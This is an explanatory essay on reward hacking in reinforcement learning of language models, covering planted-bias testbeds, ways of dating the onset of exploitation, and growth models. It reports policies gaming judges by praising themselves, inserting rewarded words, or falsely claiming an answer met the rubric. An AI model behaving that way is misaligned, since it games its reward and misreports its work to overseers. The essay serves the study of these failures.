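# How bias strength and feature cost determine how fast a policy exploits a biased reward

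## Planted biases, proxy rewards and true rewards

Reward hacking is a training failure in which a model's score rises but its work does not improve. Developers of language models often encounter it because they cannot define a good answer exactly and must train on something they can compute instead. A model may learn a rewarded quirk within a few dozen training steps, after several hundred, or never.

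*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow written instructions. A larger model graded each answer, and the researchers added a bonus to the grade of any answer that praised itself. Late in training, the model's high-scoring outputs regularly included remarks about how well the answer had met the request. The total score kept rising, while the grade without the bonus stopped improving or fell.

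### The parts of a training run

The *policy* is the model being trained. It gives a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and training shifts that distribution. A policy "praises itself" when self-praise has become likely in its answers.

The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. In the self-praise run, most of it came from a *judge*, a language model that marks answers against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. HealthBench, for example, is a set of medical conversations with rubrics, where an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric for a user whose neck is sore from leaning over a phone. Direct advice on posture earns 9 points, a suggestion to text less earns 6, and failing to say when to see a professional loses 5. On those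 three criteria alone, an answer that gave only the posture advice would score (9 − 5) / (9 + 6), or about 0.27.

The *true reward* measures what the designers want. Nobody has it outside a testbed, because a careful, unbiased reader would have to judge every answer the policy writes. In a testbed, it is the score before the bonus is added, and researchers also call it the clean reward.

Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs repeats the same process: the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the proxy reward scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. Each update is called a *step*. An update can act only on answers the policy wrote, so a bonus for a feature that never appears in them has no effect.

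Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way of doing the update. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and judges each against the rest of the group. In its standard form the advantage of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

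Best-of-N samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy. A larger N selects more strongly for both real quality and the proxy's errors.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's current probability and its probability before training. Training maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence, so β sets how much a given amount of movement must raise the reward to be worthwhile. Making a habit routine incurs a large penalty if the habit was very rare at the start, and a small one if it already appeared in half the answers.

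### The planted-bias reward

A planted bias is a bonus for an irrelevant feature, which researchers add on purpose to an otherwise sound reward:

proxy = true + α·b

Here b equals 1 when the answer has the biased feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the strength of the bias in units of reward. Suppose α is 0.5 and the biased feature is self-praise. An answer with a true reward of 0.8 and no self-praise scores 0.8, while one with a true reward of 0.4 and self-praise scores 0.9, so the update favours the worse answer. When only the worse of two answers has the feature, the bonus reverses their ranking if their true rewards differ by less than α.

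If we average the equation over a batch, the gap between mean proxy reward and mean true reward equals α·p, where p is the prevalence of the feature, the share of answers that show it. Anyone who knows α and logs both rewards can therefore calculate p.

The equation also lets researchers apply a definition of reward hacking exactly, though the definitions in use differ slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a strict definition from earlier theoretical work, in which raising the imperfect proxy lowers the true objective. Wang and colleagues use a looser one, in which hacking occurs when the expected bias term rises while the expected true reward falls or stays flat. A run in which quality stalls and self-praise takes over counts as hacking only under the looser definition. Distinguishing a stall from a decline requires a separate record of the true reward.

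### Why plant a bias at all

Self-praise has also appeared without being planted. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their policy rapidly exploited particular rubric criteria early in training. In response, they added a filter that gives a score of zero to any answer containing "laudatory self-evaluation" or gratuitous praise of the user's question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite another group whose models fooled the judge with verbose evaluations of their own work. We can learn little from such cases about how fast a policy exploits a bias.

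Wang and colleagues model an ordinary judge's score as the sum of true quality, a joint function of all the judge's biases, and noise. Only the sum is visible, so we can't tell from a rising score curve whether the answers are improving or the policy is getting better at exploiting the judge's biases.

*OPD Before RL* contains an example that involves no planted bias. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, one policy replied that the derivation was present, that the answer ran to at least 7,000 words and that it met the rubric. The judge gave this reply full marks, but gave only 0.648 to a differently trained policy that wrote out actual formulas. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the suspect answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the first policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. It took this deliberate check to show that about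 half of the policy's reward had come from answers that *OPD Before RL* describes as claiming compliance without the required content.

A second, more careful set of judges can stand in for the true reward after the run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used such reference judges and found that large gains under a weak judge did not carry over to the reference judges. This substitute has limits, because in the same experiments stronger judging did not prevent hacking where the rubric left out important failures.

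Biases also occur together. Huang and colleagues built a filter that catches flattery of the user and flattery of the answer together, which is sensible if the aim is to stop both. However, the filter cannot show how much each kind of flattery had been adding to the reward, or which would have spread first on its own.

Researchers also need to know when exploitation began to study what makes it fast or slow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first clearly noticed in November 2025 that its models mentioned goblins and gremlins too often. Months later, staff traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, in which they had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors with creatures. Even after finding the cause, OpenAI could say only that the habit may have started before November.

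When researchers plant a bias, they can log the true reward next to the proxy, change that bias while holding the rest of the set-up fixed, and date the start of exploitation once they agree on a threshold for it. Planted biases are somewhat less realistic, though, because the equation adds the same bonus to every answer with the feature and none to the rest, while real biases are less consistent. The Nerdy reward, for example, had a strong tendency to favor answers with creature words, but this was far from a fixed bonus. It scored those answers above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

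### CHERRL: a clean judge and a bias detector

The self-praise run comes from CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). The policy is Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, trained using GRPO with a KL-regularised objective. Two judges evaluate every answer. One scores it against the rubric, and this score is the clean reward. The other checks only whether the biased feature is present, and its yes-or-no output is b in the equation. Both judges use Qwen3.5-27B, so differences between underlying models cannot affect the result. The standard bonus is 0.5, and Wang and colleagues repeated some runs at 0.3 and 1.0.

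They planted four biases:

- *lexical*, a bonus for specific words;
- *tone*, a bonus for blessing phrases;
- *self-praise*, a bonus for explicit self-commendation;
- *format*, a bonus for a specific structure.

The first and last biases affect only the surface of an answer, while tone and self-praise change what it communicates. Each bias was used in training on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, making eight combinations of bias and data. VerInstruct is a collection of instructions with constraints that a grader can verify.

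The same label can refer to different features. On VerInstruct the lexical feature was a family of words around "empower", and on HealthBench it was a closing phrase like "feel free to ask". Comparing "lexical bias" across the two datasets therefore changes the feature as well as the task.

The bigger reservation is that CHERRL's "clean" true reward is itself a language model's score, with whatever biases that model has. To check it, two of the paper's authors marked answers from 24 randomly sampled evaluation steps by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is small next to a bonus of 0.5, but an average doesn't show whether the judge increasingly overscores answers as training goes on. If the policy also learned to exploit a weakness in the clean judge, the higher scores would appear in the logs as genuine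 improvement.

### Prime Intellect's hidden word

The second testbed is a set of small environments that use no judges. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, describes them in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The policy is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, and a run lasts 100 steps with a batch size of 128. One such run cost $0.64 and took half an hour. The training experiments for CHERRL used roughly 2,000 hours on high-end H100 processors.

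A typical prompt is a request for a short response about the benefits of exercise that follows nine rules. For instance, the response must have exactly five sentences, use no commas or capital letters, and include the word "energy" at least twice. A program checks the rules, and in the basic configuration the *visible reward* is the average over the checks. The *hidden reward* is 1 if the response contains an arbitrarily chosen word, such as "silver", and 0 if not. No prompt includes an instruction to use that word. The main advantage of this design is that the presence of the feature is always objective, although the visible reward measures only compliance with the rules and not the quality of the prose.

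The two rewards combine as a weighted mixture and not as a plain bonus:

combined = (1 − w)·visible + w·hidden

Dividing this by (1 − w) gives visible + [w/(1 − w)]·hidden, which is the planted-bias equation with α = w/(1 − w). For example, a weight of one third corresponds to a bonus of 0.5. The division changes the overall scale of the reward. Methods that divide by the group's standard deviation, such as standard GRPO, cancel this scale and give the same advantages for both forms. If the method does not do this, or if there is a KL penalty, raising w also weakens the visible reward in absolute terms, so w does not measure bias strength alone.

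Prime Intellect varied the conditions around the hidden word one at a time. The team changed the difficulty of the visible task and how the checks added up to a score. They also tried a rule under which any use of the hidden word incurred a penalty, and system prompts that warned against related words or permitted the model to pursue a higher score. In a separate set of runs, they dropped the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded one word at a time from a list chosen to range from natural to out of place.

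### Strength, correlation and cost

Both testbeds exist to explain differences in speed, and three properties of a bias are the candidates.

*Strength*, written α, is the size of the bonus. If the judge's quality score runs from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.5 raises the reward as much as a quality improvement of half the scale.

*Correlation with quality*, or entanglement, is the statistical association between the feature and the true reward in the policy's answers. If careful answers use headings more often than careless ones, a bonus for headings goes mostly to answers that already deserved a high score.

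*Feature cost* is how hard a feature is to produce. It covers the feature's rarity, the skill it takes and the true quality lost by including it. Before training on the forest story, Llama-3.2-1B used "whisper" in about 84% of its outputs and "Tuesday" in 0.16%, or roughly one in 640.

These properties are harder to separate in an experiment than in theory. A feature that spoils the answer is both costly and negatively correlated with quality. In CHERRL the researchers set only the strength directly. Correlation and cost depend on the choice of feature and dataset, so replacing self-praise with a stock phrase may change both, and the researchers have to measure each separately. Prime Intellect's word list comes closer to varying rarity alone, though its words also differ in how well they suit a story about a forest.

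## How the speed of exploitation is measured

When researchers say that a policy exploited one bias faster than another, they may mean that exploitation started earlier, spread more quickly once it had started, or ended up in more of the answers, or that true quality fell sooner. Which bias counts as faster can depend on the measure, even in two hypothetical 400-step runs that both start with the biased feature in 2% of answers.

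| Step | 0 | 100 | 250 | 270 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, prevalence | 2% | 20% | 42% | 45% | 50% | 70% |
| Run B, prevalence | 2% | 2% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Run A, true reward | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Run B, true reward | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

If onset means reaching 20% prevalence, Run A starts 150 steps before Run B. If it means reaching 50%, Run B starts first, at step 270 rather than 300. Run B also has the faster *ramp*, the rise between two fixed levels. It goes from 20% to 50% in 20 steps, while Run A takes 200. Run A finishes with the higher prevalence, but its true reward is back at its starting value, while Run B has lost a third of its true reward.

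In real runs too, a later onset does not always mean a higher benchmark score. In the CHERRL runs on VerInstruct, self-praise had the latest onset, at step 478, but the self-praise policy scored lowest when Wang and colleagues tested the trained policies on IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following. It scored 23.7, compared with 27.3 for the lexical policy, which had its onset at step 116, and 33.3 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

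True quality can also start to fall before the measured onset of exploitation. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true measure. They date onset to the first checkpoint at which at least a quarter of outputs are hacks, provided the next evaluation confirms this. Onset came at about step 164, but the pass rate on the complete tests had already peaked at 0.49 near step 100. It later fell to 0.12. Quality fell before onset partly because an output counted as a hack only if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and under 0.1 on the complete ones. Solutions that satisfied the proxy and some of the complete tests became more common first, and these lowered quality without counting as hacks.

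### Where researchers put the threshold

CHERRL's onset rule requires a run to meet two conditions at the same step. The mean gap between proxy and clean reward must reach a threshold, and the biased feature must appear in a given share of the answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. Wang and colleagues average both signals over five steps to reduce noise. They combine three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidate onsets per run. The published onset is the most frequent candidate, or the earlier one in a tie, and an interval runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

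Five of the paper's authors also rated how visible the feature was in 120 shuffled answers, without knowing the training step, and all five agreed on 85. This is good evidence that people can recognise the features, but it doesn't establish whether exploitation begins at 15% or at 30%. Wang and colleagues present their onsets as an operational reference, not as ground truth.

Other groups use a single threshold. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study coding problems with a known loophole and define *t50* as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. Prime Intellect likewise counts the steps until half of the outputs contain the hidden word. A threshold this high is hard to cross by chance, but a run reaches it some time after exploitation begins. The delay is small in Prime Intellect's runs, where the hidden word typically went from near zero to about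 half of outputs in roughly 20 steps, and large in a slow run like the invented Run A.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for policies trained against judges with existing flaws. Every 10 steps, the policy answers 100 problems twice, and the researchers count the answers that match a known trick, are wrong, and still pass the judge. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the share of these answers is at least 0.05 above its value at step 0, or at least ten more answers out of 200. Subtracting the starting value keeps the judge's initial errors from counting as exploitation.

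None of these thresholds has a deep justification. EleutherAI, a research group, used an exploit rate of 10% when it looked for early signs of hacking in a fine-tuned model. It acknowledged that it had chosen this figure arbitrarily and tried no others. Lyu and colleagues did test a range of thresholds, from 0.025 to 0.10, on their 24 core runs. The number of onsets varied between 9 and 12, and their main finding held throughout.

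The measured onset step depends heavily on how onset is defined. If prevalence in Run A rises linearly between the entries in the table, onset is at about step 28 when defined as a rise of five percentage points, and at step 300 when defined as t50. Onset steps from papers with different definitions are therefore not comparable, even if the papers use the same model, learning rate and batch size.

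### A fixed gap threshold and a changing bonus

There is a trap here for anyone who wants to know whether a stronger bias leads to earlier exploitation. Because the average reward gap equals α·p under a yes-or-no bonus, it reaches a threshold *g* when

p = g / α.

A larger bonus lowers the prevalence needed to cross the same line:

| Gap threshold | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
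| 0.08 | 27% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.12 | 40% | 24% | 12% |

Suppose the size of the bonus had no effect on learning, and prevalence rose from zero by one percentage point every five steps whatever the value of α. With a gap threshold of 0.10, we would record an onset at step 167 for the weak bias and at step 50 for the strong one, even though the two policies behaved identically.

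CHERRL's second condition gives some protection, because a large gap is not enough if few high-scoring answers show the feature. But the bonus also affects which answers count as high-scoring. An answer without the feature needs a clean score of 0.99 to count, while an answer with it needs only 0.69 when α is 0.3 and 0.49 when α is 0.5. When α is 1.0, any clean score is enough for an answer with the feature.

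For example, suppose a policy uses the feature in 10% of its answers, regardless of their quality. Suppose also that 20% of all answers have a clean score of at least 0.99, 40% have at least 0.69 and 60% have at least 0.49. At α = 0.3, the high-scoring group then consists of 4% of all answers with the feature (0.10 × 0.40) and 18% without it (0.90 × 0.20), so the feature's share of the group is 4/22, or 18%. The same calculation gives 25% at α = 0.5 and 36% at α = 1.0. The share would fall below a 20% threshold only at α = 0.3, even though the policy uses the feature equally often in all three cases.

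For CHERRL's format bias on VerInstruct, the definition of onset may account for most of the shift in onset between bias strengths. When Wang and colleagues raised α from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 1.0, the published onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262. But the feature's prevalence reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312, so the policy did not learn the format noticeably sooner under a larger bonus. The definition cannot explain every shift in the sweep, because the prevalence curve itself moved earlier for the lexical bias on HealthBench.

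Researchers can correct for this by dividing the logged gap by α, which recovers prevalence across all answers, and applying the same threshold to the result at every bias strength.

### Gradual and repeated onsets

A second problem with the format run is that its 12 candidate onsets at α = 0.5 range from step 301 to step 443. This is a width of 142 steps, compared with 4 to 46 for the other five hacked runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a gradual change, in which answers first took on a loose three-part structure and only later settled into a rigid template. A single onset step describes such a run poorly, and the published figure of 301 is the earliest candidate.

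All 12 threshold pairs still rank the biases in the same order, because none of the six intervals overlap. The distance between runs is less certain. On VerInstruct, the format bias may have preceded self-praise by as few as 35 steps or as many as 191.

These intervals cover only the choice of threshold within a run. They don't include the variation from training the same policy again with a different random seed, which evidence from coding tasks suggests matters more. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times. They repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for a recipe that presented the least hack-prone problems first.

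Single runs should vary more than medians of five. On HealthBench, CHERRL's tone bias had its onset at step 68 and its lexical bias at step 91, about a third later. If onset varies as much across seeds in CHERRL as in the coding runs, a repeat could reverse that order. The gap between the lexical bias and self-praise, which had its onset at step 460, is much too large to attribute to seed variation.

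### Runs that never cross the threshold

Some runs end before exploitation starts, as happened in CHERRL with the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that both policies would have found the bias with much more training, but the runs show only that exploitation did not start in the time available.

Leaving out runs with no onset is the worst option, because it removes the slowest cases and makes exploitation look faster than it was. It can also discard most of the data. Of the 33 main runs in which Lyu and colleagues had made the tricks more common beforehand, 21 had no onset.

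Deng and colleagues instead assign the final step, T, to a run that never reaches 50%. This keeps the run in the sample and doesn't affect the median as long as clearly more than half the runs reach 50%. When most runs don't, the median equals T. This probably explains why, for a recipe with a lower learning rate, the median of five runs predicted the median of the other five with an error of exactly zero. Without that recipe, the average error rises from 23.5% to about 27%.

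A better approach is to treat these runs as *censored*, which means recording that onset came later than the last step observed. Prime Intellect does this informally for the word "Tuesday", which it lists as taking more than 100 steps. When training stopped, the word was in 47.7% of outputs, or 61 in a batch of 128, and three more would have counted as onset.

Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as patients' survival times, accounts for runs that end without an onset of exploitation. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs still free of exploitation at each step. At each onset, we multiply the current estimate by the fraction of runs under observation that did not have one. Suppose three of five runs have onsets at steps 60, 90 and 150, one stops at step 100 without an onset, and one reaches step 300 without an onset. The estimate falls to 4/5 at step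 60 and then to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at step 90. Only two runs remain under observation by step 150, so it falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. If we had dropped the two runs without onsets, we would have concluded that every policy exploits the bias by step 150.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to measure the first step at which an agent ends an episode by making a claim, censoring episodes at 20 steps. It also reports the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to a fixed horizon. For the five runs above and a horizon of 300 steps, this gives an average of 60 + 24 + 36 + 45 = 165 steps without exploitation. If all runs have the same length, the restricted mean equals the ordinary mean with T assigned to the runs without an onset. Deng and colleagues' convention is therefore reasonable for averages if readers know the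 horizon.

Censoring is harder to handle when several tricks compete, because a trick that takes over a run crowds out the others. Once one trick reaches onset, Lyu and colleagues stop observing the others in that run. Their Cox model, a regression for the rate at which events occur, therefore estimates how quickly a trick reaches onset while no other has done so, not how long the other tricks would have taken on their own.

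### What to report

The most useful thing a paper can publish is the full prevalence curve, measured over all outputs and plotted with the true reward, because readers can then apply their own threshold and measure the ramp between any two levels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against an imperfect automatic checker, reports an experiment in which the share of test outputs that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correct outputs fell from 30.5% to 2.2% and hacked outputs rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Each measure moved in the same direction in all five seeds. More than half of the outputs were hacks before reinforcement learning began, so t50 would put the onset at the very start and miss the whole change. Prime Intellect's "whisper" has the same problem, because it was in most stories before training and so took zero steps to reach 50%.

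Any claim about a modest difference in speed needs several seeds per setting, and each seed's curve is more informative than an average. If one run jumps from 0% to 100% at step 100 and another does so at step 300, their average stays at 50% for 200 steps, which looks like a gradual rise that neither run had. A paper should also report how many runs had no onset and how long each one lasted, because 600 steps without an onset are much stronger evidence that a bias is exploited slowly than 100 are.

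## How a rewarded feature spreads through a policy

The prevalence curve of a rewarded feature often stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply. Simple models of training produce this shape even when the training setup stays fixed throughout the run, so a sharp rise does not by itself show that something happened to the policy just before it.

The models below follow one feature that earns a bonus of α and is independent of quality. Good and bad answers show it equally often, and adding it leaves the true reward unchanged. The models also leave out sampling noise and, at first, the KL penalty. They reduce the whole policy to its prevalence p, and the algebra is simplest with the *log-odds* of the feature:

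z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A prevalence of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 10% corresponds to −2.2, 1% to −4.6 and 0.1% to −6.9. For a rare feature, each tenfold drop in prevalence lowers z by about 2.3. The two speeds are related by

dp/dt = p(1 − p)·dz/dt,

so a steady rise in z moves p very little near 0% or 100% and fastest at 50%.

One number can represent a policy only if training mainly changes how often the policy does things it can already do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model for which this is roughly true. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" otherwise. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then ran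 reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers under either name. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A-labelled questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on similar questions labelled B. The original model had scored 0.65, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing habit more common without adding much skill. But Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model as a mixture of two habits, and a naturally occurring quirk may not separate so cleanly from the rest of a policy.

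### Growth at a constant rate

The simplest update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this form for the natural policy gradient, a method that measures step size by how much the policy's output probabilities change. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the same update to the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to model populations in which types with above-average payoffs spread.

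An answer with the feature gets an extra factor of exp(ηα). The factor from the true reward is the same on average for answers with and without the feature, because the two are independent, so it cancels when we take the odds. Each step therefore adds ηα to the log-odds:

dz/dt = ηα

Prevalence then follows an S-curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p0)/p0]·exp(−ηαt)),

and reaches 50% after ln((1 − p0)/p0)/(ηα) steps. For a rare feature this is close to ln(1/p0)/(ηα).

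Suppose ηα is 0.1 and the feature starts in 0.1% of answers. Prevalence reaches 1% at step 23, 10% at step 47, 50% at step 69 and 90% at step 91. A plot of prevalence would look almost flat for the first half of this period and then climb steeply to 90% in the second, although the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Doubling α would halve all of these times, including the time from 10% to 90%.

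### Plain gradient ascent

Ordinary gradient ascent treats rare features less kindly. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable number, equal to the log-odds z. The expected bonus is α·p, and its slope with respect to z is α·p(1 − p), so

dz/dt = ηα·p(1 − p).

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the log-odds z now rise 250 times more slowly than at 50%, because the policy rarely writes the feature and so the feature contributes little to the average update. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) give the general rule for a policy with a separate logit, or adjustable score, for each option. Each logit changes at a rate equal to its option's probability times that option's advantage. Separate logits for "feature" and "no feature" would make z change twice as fast without changing the shape of the curve.

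Integrating the equation from p0 to 50% gives

t50 = [(1 − p0)/p0 − p0/(1 − p0) + 2·ln((1 − p0)/p0)] / (ηα),

which is roughly 1/(ηα·p0) when p0 is small. The table lists the time to 50% in units of 1/(ηα). The step size has a different effect in the two models, so the useful comparison is down each column.

| Starting prevalence | Constant-rate growth | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
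| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 10,017 |

Making the feature ten times rarer adds a fixed delay in the left column and multiplies the delay by about ten in the right column. Real training looks more like the left column in at least one respect. For words that started above 1%, Prime Intellect found that doubling the starting frequency saved about three to five steps, whereas the plain-gradient model predicts it would halve the wait. The optimiser may be part of the reason, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which partly makes up for a weak signal.

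Plain gradient ascent also favours whatever is already common, even between behaviours with equal rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two habits tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead. Under constant-rate growth their ratio would stay fixed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a related feedback for a checker that gives the same reward to correct answers and to hacks, meaning wrong answers that it accepts. It splits the growth in the odds of a hack, relative to a correct answer, into two terms:

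- *Hack bias* is never negative and becomes larger as hacks make up more of the accepted answers, because each update then reinforces more of them.
- *Leakage* is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be negative too, and a large enough negative value reverses the growth.

In a neural network, all answers share parameters, so learning to answer well can speed up or slow down the spread of a hack that the policy has hardly used. A model with one adjustable number doesn't have this leakage.

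With three options, a rare exploit can even lose probability while it has the highest reward. Mei and Osband use rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which we can read as an exploit, a good answer and a poor answer. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, plain gradient ascent took more than 7,000 iterations to escape an inferior option. If the probabilities reach 2%, 90% and 8%, for example, the good answer's logit rises at 0.056 per unit of time and the exploit's at only 0.003, so the exploit's share shrinks. This can't happen under constant-rate growth, where any option with an above-average reward gains share. It also doesn't happen near an inferior option under the modified gradient that Mei and Osband propose, which in its limiting form discards every option with below-average reward. They prove an escape time for that method that grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds. How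 long a rare exploit takes to spread therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

### Division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, and the bonus itself adds to that standard deviation. Let σ be the spread of the true reward within a group. A yes-or-no bonus of size α has variance α²p(1 − p), and the variances add because the feature is independent of quality. Answers with the feature then have an average advantage that is higher by

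α / √(σ² + α²p(1 − p)),

and the plain-gradient equation becomes

dz/dt = ηα·p(1 − p) / √(σ² + α²p(1 − p)).

When the true reward doesn't vary, σ is zero and α cancels. The equation reduces to dz/dt = η√(p(1 − p)), so a tiny bonus spreads as fast as a large one. Mroueh (2025) analyses this purely binary reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also uses it to derive the size of the gradient. Mroueh shows that a successful answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is about 10 when 1% of answers succeed and 1 when half do. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives rare successes a large boost, but not enough to make up fully for their rarity. Implementations often add a small constant to the variance, so in practice a sufficiently tiny bonus has less effect.

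When σ is not zero, the size of the bonus matters most while the feature is rare. The next table sets σ to 0.2 and gives the difference in advantage between answers with and without the feature:

| Prevalence | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | Ratio of α = 1.0 to α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.48 | 2.43 | 4.48 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.29 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

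The factor ηp(1 − p) is the same across each row, so the ratios also compare the speeds of growth. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 makes the log-odds grow about three times as fast at 1% prevalence, but only about 1.5 times as fast at 50%. The effect shrinks because a strong bonus soon becomes the main source of variation in the group's rewards, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that is nearly proportional to α. The bonus contributes as much variance as the true reward once prevalence reaches about 4% with α = 1.0 and 20% with α = 0.5, but it never contributes that much with α = 0.3.

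Bias strength should therefore affect the timing of the onset more than the length of the ramp. If η is 0.5, the rise from 1% to 20% takes about 140 steps at α = 0.3 and 54 at α = 1.0, a 2.6-fold difference. The rise from 20% to 50% takes about 11 and 7 steps, a 1.6-fold difference.

This prediction doesn't depend on the plain-gradient factor p(1 − p), because dividing the constant-rate equation by the same standard deviation leaves the ratios in the table unchanged. The ratios do depend on σ. With σ = 0.5, the ratio would be 3.3 at 1% prevalence and 2.5 at 50%, so bias strength would affect onset and ramp more evenly. Measurements only partly support the prediction. The ramp of CHERRL's format bias hardly changed with α, but the time the bias took to reach 20% hardly changed either.

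A KL penalty adds a ceiling. Mroueh studies a version of GRPO in which each round finds the best policy for the current advantages minus the penalty, and the log-odds of success after each round are

z_new = z0 + 1 / (β·√(p(1 − p) + ε)).

Here z0 is the starting log-odds, p is the success rate in the previous round and ε is the small constant added to the variance. The policy remains tied to its starting point, and its success rate settles above the starting rate but not necessarily near 100%. If a feature that starts at 1% prevalence is the only thing that earns reward, a β of 5 would hold it at about 3%, while a β of 1 would let it rise to nearly 100%. A run can therefore stay below an onset threshold indefinitely, but only with a much heavier penalty than developers normally use.

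### S-curves and phase transitions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early version of the claim that reward hacking arrives abruptly. They varied their agents' capability by changing model size, training time, observation noise and how finely the agents could choose their actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once capability passed a threshold, and true reward fell sharply. They called these shifts phase transitions and warned that the shifts make monitoring harder.

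Most of these comparisons are between agents with different capabilities, so a threshold in them doesn't imply a sudden change within a single run. A steep rise within a run may just be an S-curve plotted on a linear axis.

Prime Intellect's hidden-word runs show how far this simple explanation goes. The company divides a run into three phases:

1. In the baseline phase, the word "silver" is almost absent, and so is any variation in the hidden reward within a group.
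2. In the fast ramp, the word spreads to about half of outputs and the variance climbs steeply.
3. At *liftoff*, the word passes 50% and stays above it. The variance then collapses as nearly every output in a group comes to contain the word.

In every run that hacked, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of liftoff, when between 34% and 58% of outputs contained "silver". Prime Intellect interprets this as evidence that the gradient signal is strongest at the moment of hacking. But much of the result follows from arithmetic, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is prevalence. This peaks at 50%, and Prime Intellect defines liftoff as the point where prevalence passes 50%. At 34%, the variance is already 90% of its maximum. Prevalence also rises fastest at 50% in all three growth equations, so we can't use the peak to determine which is right.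 The peak is a late warning, because about half of the outputs already contain the word by then.

A log-odds plot is more informative because growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line from the first step, so there is no sudden event to explain. Under the plain-gradient and GRPO equations, the line curves smoothly upwards until prevalence reaches 50%. A sharp bend, a fall or a long flat stretch at a rate we can measure suggests that something else is affecting the growth.

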